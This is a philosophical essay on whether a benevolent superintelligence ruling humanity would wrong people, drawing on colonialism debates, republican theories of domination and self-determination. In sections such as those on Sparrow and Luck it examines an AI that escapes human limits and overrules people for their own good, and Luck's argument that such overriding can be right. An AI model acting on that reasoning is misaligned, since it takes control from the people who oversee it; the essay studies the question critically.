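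The history supports this claim less strongly than the slogans suggest. None of these politicians had lived under a ruler as good as the one in the test case, and none expected independence to turn out badly. Quezon said he would choose a hellish Filipino government over a heavenly American one, but he also told his audience that the Commonwealth was the best government the Philippines had ever had. Nkrumah accepted the danger of self-government but hoped it would bring prosperity. Both may have sincerely preferred being badly governed by their own people, but neither thought he was making that choice. The slogans also don't explain what is missing under a good foreign government, or why its absence would wrong anyone.

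## The view that people have a claim to author their institutions

One proposal is that a good foreign government deprives people of authorship of their institutions. People have authorship when their institutions result from and express what they jointly decide or willingly sustain. A benevolent outside ruler might give people exactly the laws they would have written, but they would not have written them. Philosophers who take this view disagree about whether people must make the decisions themselves or need only willingly support the institutions they have. This disagreement matters most for people who are happy with their ruler.

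### Three explanations of why empires had to end

Nearly everyone now agrees that decolonization was morally required. Stilz argues that there must have been something wrong with colonies and their rulers staying together, however the connection began. She doesn't think the need to undo past conquests explains the requirement, because France took Languedoc by force in the thirteenth century and the United States took its Southwest in 1848, and she doesn't think either has to give the land back.

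Instrumentalists say colonialism was wrong because colonial governments violated people's rights. This easily explains what was wrong with King Leopold of Belgium's rule in the Congo, where his officials held families hostage until the men brought in their quota of rubber, and up to half the inhabitants died. But Stilz objects that it considers people only as takers of institutions and not as makers, so it gives them no complaint against a reformed colonial government that protects their basic rights.

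The democratic explanation of what was wrong with colonial rule is that its subjects had no vote. On this view, British rule in India was wrong even if an independent India in the 1890s would have protected rights no better. A popular argument for the vote is that denying it to people marks them as inferior or suggests that their interests count for less. If that were all that was wrong with empire, the imperial power could have corrected it by giving everyone the vote.

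Stilz prefers what she calls the associative explanation, that colonized peoples could not affirm the institutions their rulers imposed on them. She argues for it largely by showing that giving them the vote would not have been enough.

### Annexation with equal votes

In 2011 France supported a rebellion against Muammar Qaddafi, the dictator of Libya. Stilz imagines that France had instead overthrown him, occupied the country and annexed it. France then governs Libya justly and gives the Libyans the same rights as other French citizens, including the vote. Stilz calls this case Political Incorporation and thinks the Libyans would still have a claim to their own state.

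The argument from equal status can't explain that claim. Libya was not a democracy before the annexation, so on this view it had no collective right for France to violate. Each Libyan had an individual right to a vote, and France has now given them one. That vote counts alongside 72 million others instead of 6 million, but it carries at least as much influence as a vote in Germany or the United States.

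To answer the objection that the annexation itself was undemocratic, Stilz supposes that France first holds a single referendum across both countries, which passes because most of the French vote for it. Everyone has an equal vote, yet France still seems to wrong the Libyans by giving them no separate say. The principle that everyone should have a vote can't explain why the Libyans needed a separate vote, because it doesn't settle who belongs in the electorate.

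Unlike the benevolent outside ruler, who treats people as political equals by giving none of them a vote, France does so by giving everyone a vote. But both arrangements are imposed, and more equality would not remove the Libyans' complaint. They would seem to have the same complaint even if the annexation were bloodless, so the violence of an invasion probably doesn't explain most of the reaction.

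Some real colonies have had the vote. Ireland elected members to the British Parliament from 1801 until its independence in 1922, and in the 1950s France gave the vote to all adult Algerians. Many people nevertheless regarded Irish and Algerian independence as plainly just causes. The Irish held only 105 of the 707 seats at Westminster in 1918, but as the political theorist David Miller points out in *Neo-Kantian Theories of Self-Determination*, any region of England was also in the minority. These cases are weaker evidence than the imaginary one because both peoples had old and serious grievances that their rulers had only begun to address.

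### What affirming a state involves

On Stilz's account, the people who live in a state keep it going by obeying its laws, paying their taxes, voting and helping the police, each doing a part because the others are doing theirs. The state therefore isn't separate from them, and if they do this willingly, it is their joint creation.

She therefore sets two conditions for a state's right to rule. The state must be minimally just, meaning it protects people's security and subsistence and lets them form and express political opinions. Its citizens must also, by and large, actually affirm their cooperation with one another. She doesn't require every individual's consent, or even full democracy.

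Affirmation is useful because a government that people resent has to repress them, and Stilz thinks it is also valuable in itself. If Argentina annexed Brazil tomorrow and governed it equally well, a tourist might not care, but a Brazilian who valued what Brazilians had built together would. Similarly, Stilz often disagrees with her colleagues at her university about whom to hire, but she would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even if the dean appointed the candidate she wanted.

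People can fail to affirm a government that now treats them well. Stilz compares them to the wife of a former alcoholic, who may reasonably want to leave even though he is now sober and loving. She thinks this was Ireland's situation. But she puts justice first when her two conditions conflict. If a people would set up a repressive regime after independence, she thinks foreign rule can be legitimate for a time, provided that an impartial international body, not the colonizer, judges whether they are ready.

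Affirmation can also come late, and Hawaii is her example. American planters overthrew its monarchy in 1893, and the United States annexed it five years later. Stilz writes that 93% of the population voted for statehood in 1954, and concludes that any reason to restore independence had lapsed. Her figures are wrong. Eisenhower (1959), in *Proclamation 3309*, dates the vote to 27 June 1959, and Young (2016), in *Statehood*, gives the result as 132,773 to 7,971. That is 94% of the votes cast, but only about 37% of the adults that the State of Hawaii's *Elections* lists for 1960. (Many of the others, including some 51,000 non-citizens and 45,000 military personnel, were not eligible to register.)

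The bigger difficulty is that nobody could vote for independence. The choice was between becoming a state and remaining a territory, according to Statehood Hawaii's *A statistical follow-up to the Statehood Plebiscite*. Native Hawaiians also voted in one electorate with everyone else in the islands, which is Stilz's objection to the Franco-Libyan referendum. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 108-85*, when Congress apologised for the overthrow in 1993, it acknowledged that Native Hawaiians had never directly given up their claim to sovereignty, in a referendum or otherwise. Most voters preferred statehood to territorial status, but the vote can't show that the people who lost their kingdom had come to affirm the result.

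### How a law can express what millions of people intend

In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, the philosophers Lovett and Zuehl require more than affirmation. They imagine a reliable deity giving a country an algorithm that takes in facts about social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. If the country replaced its legislature with the algorithm, all its citizens would be equally powerless, so nobody would be anyone else's political superior. Lovett and Zuehl still think the citizens would lose something.

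People under a fair, benevolent outside ruler would lose a kind of autonomy, which Lovett and Zuehl understand as being the author of one's own life. It is good to choose one's own partner and career, even if someone else would choose just as well. Citizens can't each have this sort of authorship over a law, since it can't be up to every one of them individually. But people can be joint authors of something when it expresses an intention they share.

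Suppose a couple intend to paint their house blue together. On Lovett and Zuehl's account, this joint intention has three parts:

- Each of them aims at their painting the house blue together.
- Each plans to contribute, and the plans fit. One will paint the front and back, and the other will paint the sides.
- Each is disposed to do their part only if they think the other will do enough for it to be worthwhile.

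If a couple's joint intention to have a blue house produces one in the normal way, they are its joint authors. The words "in the normal way" exclude some unusual causes. For example, if a third party constantly arranged the world so that the couple's joint intentions came true, the couple might not count as the result's authors.

Lovett and Zuehl's political example is Social Security, the American public pension system. They suppose that by 1932 many Democratic voters aimed to create it together, and that each planned to contribute by voting for Franklin Roosevelt if enough others might do the same. If this shared intention put Roosevelt in office, gave his party large majorities in Congress in 1934, and so led to the 1935 law, then the law expressed that intention. Real voters often intend something vaguer, such as a better economy, but Lovett and Zuehl think that people can jointly author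 that too.

An obvious objection is that a single voter decides nothing. If this means that the election would have gone the same way without her, defenders of the view reply that something can help cause a result without being necessary for it. If it means that she doesn't control the result, they reply that a clarinettist in a jazz quartet doesn't control the music either, but is still one of its authors.

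One might instead object that a three-hundred-millionth share in authoring a law is worth almost nothing. Lovett and Zuehl deny that authorship divides in this way. They think a person's authorship depends on how much the shared intention achieves, and that an intention doesn't become weaker when more people share it. Each person must contribute something, but only in the way that each atom in a brick contributes to breaking a window.

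This seems right about whether joint authorship is possible, but less convincing about its value. If sharing authorship does not reduce its value, it is unclear what people would lose if the whole country voted on whom each of them should marry. Lovett and Zuehl answer that people would often lose these votes, and that even the winners would get their way only because enough others happened to agree. That explains much of the loss, but some of it is probably also because each person's part in the decision is so small.

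They accept that people who lose a vote did not author that decision. Those who wanted to spend £200 billion on Britain's National Health Service instead of £190 billion may still be joint authors of its existence. A permanent minority authors very little. Real democracies therefore provide only partial and uneven authorship, but the algorithm provides none.

Lovett and Zuehl also treat authorship and equality as largely separate values. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people extra votes, which would be unequal but could still let citizens author their laws. Rule by the algorithm would treat citizens equally without letting them author their laws. The fairness complaint and the self-determination complaint are separate in the same way.

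### Hypnosis and coma

Renzo (2019), in *Why Colonialism is Wrong*, starts with an example about a family. Suppose he and his wife disagree about how to raise their children, and an outsider forces them to do it Renzo's way. Renzo gets what he wanted, but the outsider has still wronged him, because he has an interest in making the decision with her. Renzo thinks members of a political community can have the same interest in making decisions together.

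He then sets two conditions for a community to determine its own future. It has to be able to deliberate, decide and act as a group, which he calls the agency condition, and its decisions have to come from its own members, which he calls the authorship condition. A person in a coma fails the agency condition, while a person under hypnosis still acts intentionally but fails the authorship condition because the decisions are the hypnotist's.

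Annexation is like the coma because the annexed country stops existing as a group that can decide anything. Colonial rule is more like hypnosis. The colonized still pay taxes and run offices as a distinct community, but the colonizer makes their decisions or has a large part in making them. The colonizer also has the legal authority to do this, so the colony has no recognised right to object, whereas a state whose president takes foreign bribes keeps that right.

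Stilz objects to the annexation of Libya and to an ordinary colony for the same reason, that people can't affirm the arrangement. Renzo treats these as two different wrongs and looks mainly at where a community's decisions come from. He is also less demanding than Lovett and Zuehl about what citizens must have in common. In his view, citizens don't need to share an intention about policy, because a suitable voting procedure might be enough to make the decision theirs.

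Renzo is much stricter about outsiders. In 1926 Donald Cameron, the British governor of Tanganyika, set up local authorities so that traditional leaders could administer their own people. Renzo argues that British rule would have wronged them even if the policy had worked exactly as Cameron hoped, because the British would have kept a significant say. His argument would also apply to a benevolent outside ruler that let countries run most of their own affairs but kept the final say.

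The comparison with hypnosis works better for the group than for its members. A hypnotised person may not realise that anything is wrong, while colonised people usually know that someone else is deciding for them. Their minds work normally, but they have no way to turn what they think into law.

### Miller's criticism of affirmation

Miller agrees with Stilz that colonialism is wrong in itself, but doubts that affirmation can explain why. Stilz's theory developed from Immanuel Kant's view that people who can't avoid living side by side have a duty to live under common laws, and may force one another to do so. Miller argues that she abandons this idea if a group can leave whenever it stops affirming the state. Any group concentrated in one territory could then declare independence, and membership of a state would become voluntary.

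Stilz says her view differs from consent theory because it doesn't let scattered anarchists claim independence. To claim it, a group must have a territory and some way of representing its members. Miller replies that consent theorists impose similar conditions, so these conditions distinguish her view only from one that almost nobody holds.

Miller thinks the missing element is political identity. The Irish had a claim to independence because they thought of themselves as Irish and not British, even while they sent members to Westminster. Stilz suggests that Scots may have a claim partly because their political priorities are distinctive. But Miller cites surveys in which Scottish political values differ little from those in much of England, especially the north. In his view, political identity comes mostly from language, history, customs and sometimes religion.

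Miller is probably right that identity often explains why people affirm one state and not another. It doesn't follow that identity gives them the claim, any more than a shared sense of humour gives a couple the right to stay married. Stilz also accepts much of what Miller presents as a problem. She says persistent alienation gives Scotland and Quebec some claim to self-determination, which others must weigh against the costs.

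His criticism does show how much her theory depends on people's attitudes. If feeling alienated can give people a claim even when nobody has mistreated them, then people who are content might lose their claim even if nobody has ever asked them what they want.

### Would a contented humanity have a complaint?

Suppose the benevolent outside ruler has governed for three generations. Everyone alive has grown up under it, and in a free and secret poll, 95% say they are glad it is there. Stilz's remarks about Hawaii suggest that the self-determination complaint would no longer hold, even though the ruler still takes no instructions from anyone.

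Stilz requires people to affirm their cooperation with one another, and someone can approve of a ruler without doing that. She quotes a remark attributed to Albert Einstein that allegiance to a government is "a business matter", like his relationship with a life insurance company. Someone with this attitude would not mind if an equally good government took over. Stilz concedes that if most people were like this, they would have much weaker objections to a reformed empire. She predicts that most would protest loudly at a benevolent annexation, but the contented people in the poll are not protesting.

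Many of the ruler's subjects would probably be satisfied policyholders, since the ruler leaves them little to do in politics except receive good service. Strangely, Stilz's theory would then give nobody a claim against the ruler, even though the ruler fails her second condition. The ruler fails it because people aren't affirming any shared political project, but she gives a claim to self-determination only to groups that do affirm one. Similarly, Renzo says that colonial rule would not do its distinctive wrong to citizens who had no commitment to deciding things together.

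Others might sincerely believe that they all sustain the public order. In an ordinary state they would be right, because the state would collapse if everyone stopped cooperating. But a superintelligence might be able to collect taxes, patrol the streets and run the courts without human help. People's willing obedience would then be pleasant for everyone but would not sustain the public order.

Hawaii is a poor precedent here too, because its voters were choosing a larger part in government, and a benevolent outside ruler would offer people none. Statehood would let them elect senators and help choose the president. Until then they had only a delegate in Congress, which one supporter of statehood quoted in The Honolulu Advertiser remembered as second-class citizenship.

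Lovett and Zuehl have a clearer answer. They think support makes people authors only if it has effects. Most popular dictators would stay in power if they became unpopular, so their people author very little. Where people could easily dismiss their rulers, as in a small society whose elders have no police, they would at least author the fact that the elders rule. Nobody can dismiss the benevolent outside ruler, so its subjects author nothing, however much they support it. A ruler that did what its subjects would want if they knew more, as in coherent extrapolated volition, wouldn't make them authors either. Lovett and Zuehl argue that a policy doesn't express people's will just because they would have supported it under better conditions.

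However, missing something valuable is different from suffering a wrong. Someone who never learns the piano misses something, and usually nobody has wronged them. Lovett and Zuehl suggest a way across this gap when they say that parents may owe their adult children the chance to make their own decisions, even if the children have no real will of their own. Perhaps whoever holds power owes people the chance to govern themselves in the same way, whether or not they would take it. A woman who never votes still has a complaint if officials strike her name from the register. On this version a contented humanity would have a claim that it didn't care to press. But Lovett and Zuehl say much more about why self-government is valuable than about why anyone owes it to people who don't want it. (Philosophers who object to domination, meaning subjection to a power one doesn't control, have a more direct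 reason to say that contentment changes nothing.)

The contentment might also be inauthentic. Stilz says that affirmation has no moral weight if it comes from fear or indoctrination, and she requires freedom of conscience, speech and association to guard against both. Renzo gives an example of what these freedoms are meant to prevent. According to the psychiatrist Frantz Fanon, prisoners at a French detention centre in Algeria had to shout for hours that they did not belong to the independence movement, and later had to declare that they were French. Their reward was food or a pause in the torture.

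The benevolent outside ruler would do nothing like this, and it could easily grant all the freedoms on Stilz's list. Lovett (2020) sets a higher standard in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*. He argues that people's choices are less autonomous to the extent that they don't know what they are choosing, or that others have shaped their opinions by exploiting their irrationality. Persuading them with good arguments doesn't make their choices less autonomous. He imagines a democracy whose citizens know nothing about politics and believe whatever the elites tell them, while competent, benevolent technocrats hold office. He thinks that, despite its elections, this country would give its citizens little more autonomy than a benevolent dictatorship would.

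It may take very little to shape opinion. Lovett describes an experiment in which American state legislators wrote to constituents who disagreed with them about a policy. Letters that merely stated the legislator's position shifted the constituents' opinions, and adding more argument did not shift them further. A superintelligence would presumably have far more influence than a state legislator, even if it were trying not to.

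Suppose, though, that the ruler never manipulates anyone. Its schools teach children that it governs well, which is true, and they are free to examine the evidence and argue about it. The way they come to be content is hard to fault. But Lovett and Zuehl also think that authorship requires a range of options that people regard as decent and importantly different. The labourers who built the pyramids did not jointly author them, because anyone who tried to organise something else would have been executed. The ruler's subjects would be in no such danger, but they would have no more power to replace it with a different government. The ruler could learn more about their contentment by letting them govern themselves for twenty years, after which they could choose to bring it back. If they did, it would be ruling because they had decided that it should.

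## The view that a kind master is still a master

Republican philosophers have a shorter answer to whether a contented humanity would have a complaint. (They take their name from the Roman republic, not the American party.) They think people are unfree whenever someone has power over them that they do not control, however kindly that person uses it and however little they mind. Ingham and Lovett (2019), in *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, quote the seventeenth-century English republican Algernon Sidney, who wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world". (This is Frank Lovett, not the Lovett who wrote with Zuehl about joint authorship.)

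### Pettit's theory of domination

Philip Pettit developed the best-known modern version of this view. In his 1997 definition, which Sparrow's *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023) applies to AI, one agent dominates another to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It has the capacity to interfere.
2. It can do so on an arbitrary basis.
3. The interference would affect certain choices that the other is in a position to make.

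The first condition requires only that the agent could interfere. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares a free choice to a set of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any of them whenever he likes, people go through only because he lets them, even if he never shuts one. Interference includes blocking an option, attaching a penalty to it, or deceiving someone about it. The third condition means that domination can be limited to certain choices. An employer might dominate a worker over what she wears but not over how she prays.

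Interference is "arbitrary" in this sense if it depends only on the interferer's decision, and nothing forces that decision to follow the interests of the people affected, as they judge them. Even a wise and considerate decision can therefore be arbitrary. Pettit later replaced the word with "uncontrolled", as Simpson notes in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Suppose a woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her alcohol cabinet and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. When he makes her wait, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. If he kept the key for her good without her instructions, he would dominate her.

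No law can protect people from every possible interference, so Pettit offers the "eyeball test" as a rough standard for how much protection is enough. People pass if they can look one another in the eye without reason for the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, add that the test makes sense only where someone has such a power to begin with. They compare it to checking whether a child's spots have gone, which shows recovery from measles only if the child had measles.

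The benevolent outside ruler meets all three conditions, and it constantly interferes by making laws. It holds courts where people can appeal, and Pettit thinks that people's ability to contest a decision can keep it from being arbitrary. But the ruler could close or ignore the courts, so people can contest its decisions only with its permission.

### Sparrow's argument against friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of computers that had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". Many people who worry about superintelligence have since tried to work out how to make it friendly, meaning that it would go on caring about human interests. Sparrow argues that their success would not make the future Minsky described acceptable. His argument has roughly these steps:

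1. People should want to be free.
2. People are not free if anything dominates them, so they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Anything that could interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, whether or not it wants to interfere.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in their choices.
5. A friendly superintelligence would therefore dominate people, and they should not want one to exist.

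For step 4, Sparrow relies on the claim, common among people who worry about superintelligence, that it could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. Only its own friendliness would then protect anyone. He expects people would behave rather like pets, working to please the AI in case it turned against them. That worry would fade if they were certain of its goodness, but he thinks the loss of freedom is more fundamental than the anxiety. He allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but he would count that as accepting a threat rather than a gift.

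One objection is that a friendly AI would consult people. It could ask what they wanted, listen to their debates and carry out their wishes, more like a civil service than a parliament. Sparrow agrees that people can use AI as a tool in this way, but he thinks a government leaves its citizens free only if it has to listen to them. If its reasons don't convince them, they must be able to check its power and ultimately overthrow it. People could not make a superintelligence listen, even if it might listen more carefully than any government has.

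Another objection is that engineers could build the AI never to want to harm people. Sparrow admits that this pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he answers that the AI would still dominate people because it could harm them if it did want to. People would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that something with such fixed desires would be an agent, or that people could fix the desires of a superintelligence. Fixing its desires would also be dangerous if its idea of human interests came to differ from people's own.

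An AI that could not want to harm people might still overrule them for their own good, as the friend with the key did. To meet Pettit's definition, it would also have to be unable to overrule them, and then it would no longer be ruling them.

Ingham and Lovett propose a more lenient standard, which might seem to help the ruler. They think a power is constrained enough if people can ignore every motive that would lead someone to use it. People can ignore a motive if nobody would act differently once it became common knowledge that the powerful person lacked it. A man could hold his housemate captive if he were willing to go to prison for it, but nobody plans around that possibility. A wife under traditional family law might be certain that her husband would never use his legal power to stop her from working, but employers might be less sure and not bother to recruit her. They would act differently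 if it were common knowledge that he was harmless, so he still dominates her.

After a few generations, people might be able to ignore the possibility that the benevolent outside ruler would turn cruel. But they could not ignore the possibility that it would overrule them for their own good, because it does that routinely. The ruler therefore dominates them even by the lenient standard, because of this overruling rather than any risk that it will one day harm them.

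### Luck's reply

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, applies Sparrow's argument to God instead of the AI. This God only has to be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the friendly AI. It need not belong to any particular religion, and it might never intervene in the world.

Luck finds that all of Sparrow's reasons also apply to God. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and God's goodness would not prevent domination if an AI's friendliness doesn't. God might consult people, but they could not overthrow God, and nobody could look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow's doubt about fixed desires doesn't distinguish God from a friendly AI either, because a perfectly good God could not have immoral desires, and people don't usually conclude from this that God is not an agent. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's premises should therefore want God not to exist.

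Many people, including some who don't believe in God, would find this hard to accept. Luck suggests that they reject, or at least qualify, the first step, that people should want to be free. He supports this with two imagined futures. In both, a friendly superintelligence helps people create technologies that, despite its efforts, make them decadent. Afraid of losing their luxuries, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one.

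In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack before it begins. The second AI dominates people, but Luck thinks its future is plainly better. He concludes that people should want to be optimally free rather than maximally free, which means having as much freedom as they can while something can still stop them when stopping them is right.

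This would not justify constant meddling. Luck thinks it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. He also cites Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some power to dominate their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She thinks parents should still choose the least dominating arrangement they can.

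Luck's argument shows that other goods can outweigh freedom from domination, but not that people lose nothing when they are dominated. He says that the better future contains less freedom, and that the value of interfering must be weighed against that loss. People can lose something without being wronged, as a patient does when a surgeon has to amputate a leg. So even the stronger-sounding claim Luck makes at one point, that only wrongful domination should trouble people, doesn't show that justified domination takes nothing from them.

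The imagined futures also don't justify everything the benevolent outside ruler does. In the better one, the AI stops people from exterminating others, who have a strong claim not to be exterminated. It doesn't follow that the AI would also be justified in setting humanity's taxes and school curriculum, as the ruler does. The example of parents does cover that kind of interference, but Luck says he isn't arguing that adults resemble children in the relevant way.

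The comparison with God has a different weakness. Luck asks whether people should want a being to exist, which depends on how good it would be to live under it. Whether anyone wrongs them is a separate question. Nobody installed God, so a person could be glad that a benevolent God exists and still feel wronged by a company that built a benevolent ruler and put it in charge of everyone else.

### Simpson's argument that nobody can be free in this sense

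As Luck points out, Pettit himself wrote that perhaps only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain the republic he described. Simpson argues that such a republic is impossible, and that any attempt to prevent domination recreates it.

In Pettit's republic, the state protects people from one another, and the people control the state by being ready to vote, protest and, as a last resort, rebel. Simpson objects that citizens who can overpower a government by acting together can also overpower any individual citizen, and so they dominate each one. If they cannot overpower the government, the state dominates everyone, and so nobody has republican freedom in either case.

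Simpson thinks it makes no difference whether the citizens wish to gang up on anyone. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. If one master is hostile and the other two are kind, each kind master clearly dominates the slave, who is safe only as long as neither joins the hostile one. If the hostile master becomes kind too, two masters would have to turn hostile to endanger the slave, instead of one, but he would still depend on the masters' goodwill and have reason to keep them happy.

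A more realistic example is a young Dalit, a member of India's lowest social group, who draws water from a well that higher castes also use. He carries a knife and could fight off one attacker, but not several. Suppose all the villagers have sincerely rejected the caste system, and he no longer thinks about the danger. Pettit cannot conclude that he is now free, tempting as that is, because only the villagers' moral convictions have changed. If that were enough to make him free, a kind master's convictions would also free a slave.

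Simpson concludes that everyone's freedom must depend partly on other people's inner restraint, or civic virtue. This would help the case for a friendly superintelligence, because if the villagers' convictions can make the young man free, it is unclear why a reliably good ruler could not leave humanity free.

Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might act together do not yet have the power to do so. Suppose two strangers who live near a park would each like to attack a woman who jogs there, but could overpower her only together. They would need to know that they both want to attack her, and they would need an obvious plan for where and when. In a fairly healthy society, anyone who went around looking for a partner would risk exposure. The two strangers therefore don't yet have the power to attack her, and they don't dominate her. By contrast, white customers in a café in the American South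 in the early twentieth century might all have known that if one of them told a Black customer to leave, the rest would join in, in which case they dominated that customer even if none of them said anything.

The same distinction answers the dilemma about the people and the state. Citizens can be ready to resist a government that cancels elections because each expects others to join in. They don't expect others to join in attacking a randomly chosen neighbour, and the norms that help them resist the government make such an attack harder to organise.

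Ingham and Lovett support this reply with game theory. In their model, two people can interfere with a third only if both give something up. Even if both want to interfere and each knows the other does too, each may hold back because he correctly expects the other to. They say that people stuck in this position lack a real ability to interfere, however much they want to. Simpson answered Lovett and Pettit in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

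The republican reply seems right about strangers in a park, but it is weaker for small groups. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters could easily agree to act together, so the slave may well have reason to fear them. They say he fears that the masters will acquire a power to dominate him, not that they already have it, but this distinction seems to offer him little.

None of this applies to a superintelligence. A single agent does not have to find a partner or agree on a meeting place, and many copies of one AI could probably coordinate easily. Republicans can therefore consistently say that people in a decent society do not dominate one another but that a superintelligence would dominate them.

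### The departed lawgiver and the hands-off ruler

The benevolent outside ruler dominates people and also makes their laws for them. Either can happen without the other, and an objection to the ruler could be about either one.

Suppose that a superintelligence writes just laws for humanity, builds machines to enforce them, and destroys itself. The machines apply the laws mechanically and have no wishes of their own. Nobody can change the laws or the machines. The superintelligence foresaw everything that would matter, so people never suffer from an outdated rule.

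The lawgiver dominated people while it existed. Once it has gone, nobody can interfere with them at will under these laws, and they would gain nothing by flattering the machines. Pettit holds that a choice is properly unfree only when another agent controls it, while natural obstacles limit what people are able to do. The machines seem more like a natural obstacle than a master. One could reply that the lawgiver still rules through the machines, as a dead man can determine through his will who gets his house. But his heirs don't have to worry about what he will decide tomorrow, and republicans object mainly to that sort of dependence.

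The self-determination complaint is just as strong when the outside ruler is benevolent. People did not write the laws and cannot repeal them, and coming to like the laws does not make people their joint authors.

A superintelligence could leave people to govern themselves while keeping the power to interfere at any time. Southwood's *Democracy as a Modally Demanding Value* calls a colonial version of this "hands-off imperialism". In his example, Pugnatia occupies the weaker country of Pacifistia for its uranium and for military advantage. It lets the Pacifistians keep electing governments and making their own domestic laws, as long as they don't get in its way.

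Southwood's kingdom of Monarcho is a cleaner example because nobody steals anything. Its absolute monarch prefers his harem to politics, and his brothers, who admire Thomas Paine and John Stuart Mill, set up elections. The people of Monarcho govern themselves enthusiastically, but the monarch could end their self-government by calling the army.

Southwood rejects several explanations of what is undemocratic about hands-off imperialism. Such rule need not make the loss of self-government more likely, because Pugnatia may be keeping out a much nastier neighbour, Fascistia. It need not go against the people's will, because the Pacifistians may have grown used to it or profit from it. It also need not restrict speech and protest, because a strong enough occupier has no reason to fear either. The same could easily be true of rule by a hands-off superintelligence.

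Southwood's own explanation is that democracy requires both self-governance and self-rule. A people has self-governance if its will actually determines its laws, and self-rule if its will would still do so if certain things changed. One such change is a change of mind by whoever holds the highest authority, and self-rule in Monarcho would not survive it. Another is a change of mind by the people. If the Pacifistians decided to expel Pugnatia, they could not do so while the occupation lasted. Southwood compares this to friendship. Someone who would drop a rich companion if the money ran out is not a true friend, even if the money never runs out.

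The complaint about domination therefore applies to the hands-off ruler, but the complaint about lost authorship hardly does, because people still decide their laws together. The main exception is the ruler's own position, which people did not choose and cannot end.

The departed lawgiver also denies people self-rule, since its laws would stay the same even if people came to want different ones. Southwood would make an exception for some permanent laws, because he thinks self-rule doesn't require that people be able to abolish democracy or strip a minority of its rights. If the lawgiver had left only laws against doing those things and let people decide everything else, Southwood might have no objection.

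It matters whether the hands-off superintelligence rules at all. Southwood points out that the United States or China could probably end self-government in New Zealand if they wanted to. He thinks New Zealand still governs itself, because neither country has authority there. A superintelligence that had no authority over people might likewise leave them self-governing, even if it had the power to end their self-government, though Sparrow would still say that it dominated them.

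Most people would probably rather live under the hands-off ruler than the departed lawgiver, if they were sure the ruler would stay hands-off. They could argue about their laws, get them wrong and change them, whereas under the lawgiver they would have no master but also nothing to decide. Southwood doesn't claim that self-rule is worth more than self-governance, and he allows that it can make sense to sacrifice self-rule to keep self-governance. If people are right to prefer the hands-off ruler, then most of what is wrong with a reliably benevolent ruler is that it makes people's decisions for them, and its power to do so is a smaller part of the wrong. The preference would weaken quickly if people doubted the hands-off ruler's restraint, so some of the ordinary horror of having a master is probably fear of what he might do.

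## The view that outside rule ranks people as inferiors

Having a master may also be horrible partly because it is humiliating. A master outranks his slaves as well as having power over them, and some philosophers think this difference in rank is what people really object to in colonies and dictatorships. On this view, people with no say rank below whoever has one, which is unfair to them even if they get everything else they are due. This threatens the distinction between the fairness complaint and the self-determination complaint. If having no say is itself unfair, then even a benevolent outside ruler is unfair, and the self-determination complaint is a fairness complaint about rank.

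This view rests on the ideal of relational equality, in which nobody ranks as another's inferior. A butler might earn as much as his employer and still rank as his inferior.

### Equal and reciprocal terms

Ypi (2013), in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, argues that colonialism is wrong because it denies people equal and reciprocal terms of political association. She doesn't think the wrong lies in taking other people's land, partly because early theories of land rights often favoured the colonizers. The jurist Emer de Vattel, for example, held that people who lived by hunting and herding used more land than they needed, so more crowded nations could lawfully take some of it. Ypi objects that the colonizers settled such questions by themselves. Following Kant, she thinks peoples who meet have a duty to work out common terms on which each gets an equal hearing. Even if one side is morally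 wrong to refuse a fair offer, the other side may not impose it.

An association can fail this standard in how its rules come about or in what the rules say. Most colonies failed in both ways, but Ypi thinks the first is enough, so even benign colonialism is wrong. She compares it to forced marriage. Parents force their child to marry a drinker who rules the household with an iron fist. Later they see their mistake, end the marriage, and force the child to marry someone richer and more sophisticated. The second spouse is better, but the child had no say in either marriage. Ypi leaves open whether the improvement could ever justify the wrong. (Laura Valentini disputes that there is a distinct procedural wrong here at all.)

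On this view, Stilz's annexed Libyans would have a complaint even with full French voting rights, because France set up the union alone. Ypi also thinks later equality can repair the wrong. The people of Guadeloupe and Martinique, once French colonies, are now French citizens with seats in both houses of parliament, and in her view France no longer does them an injustice.

The benevolent outside ruler imposes its terms. But Ypi asks both that people have a say and that they have an equal one. Colonies denied people both, so we can't tell from colonial history which of the two matters. The case of the outside ruler separates the two, because humans are on equal terms with one another but none of them has a say.

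Suppose we change Ypi's marriage example so that a computer assigns everyone a spouse by the same rules. Its matches are excellent and don't favor the rich, but nobody can refuse. These are still forced marriages, even though the computer ranks nobody below anybody else. So the comparison suggests that having no say can wrong people without making them inferior to anyone.

### Equality that people can see

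Thomas Christiano gives a different reason why fair treatment includes having a say. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), he argues that a government must advance people's interests equally, and that people must be able to see that it does. This is difficult because people disagree about what equal treatment would be, and everyone's judgment leans towards their own interests and experience. If one group governs alone, however conscientiously, the others have good reason to suspect that it has confused its own point of view with the common good. Christiano thinks that people can recognise an equal vote as a form of equal treatment despite their disagreements, and that refusing some people a vote is a public way of treating their judgment as worth less than other people's.

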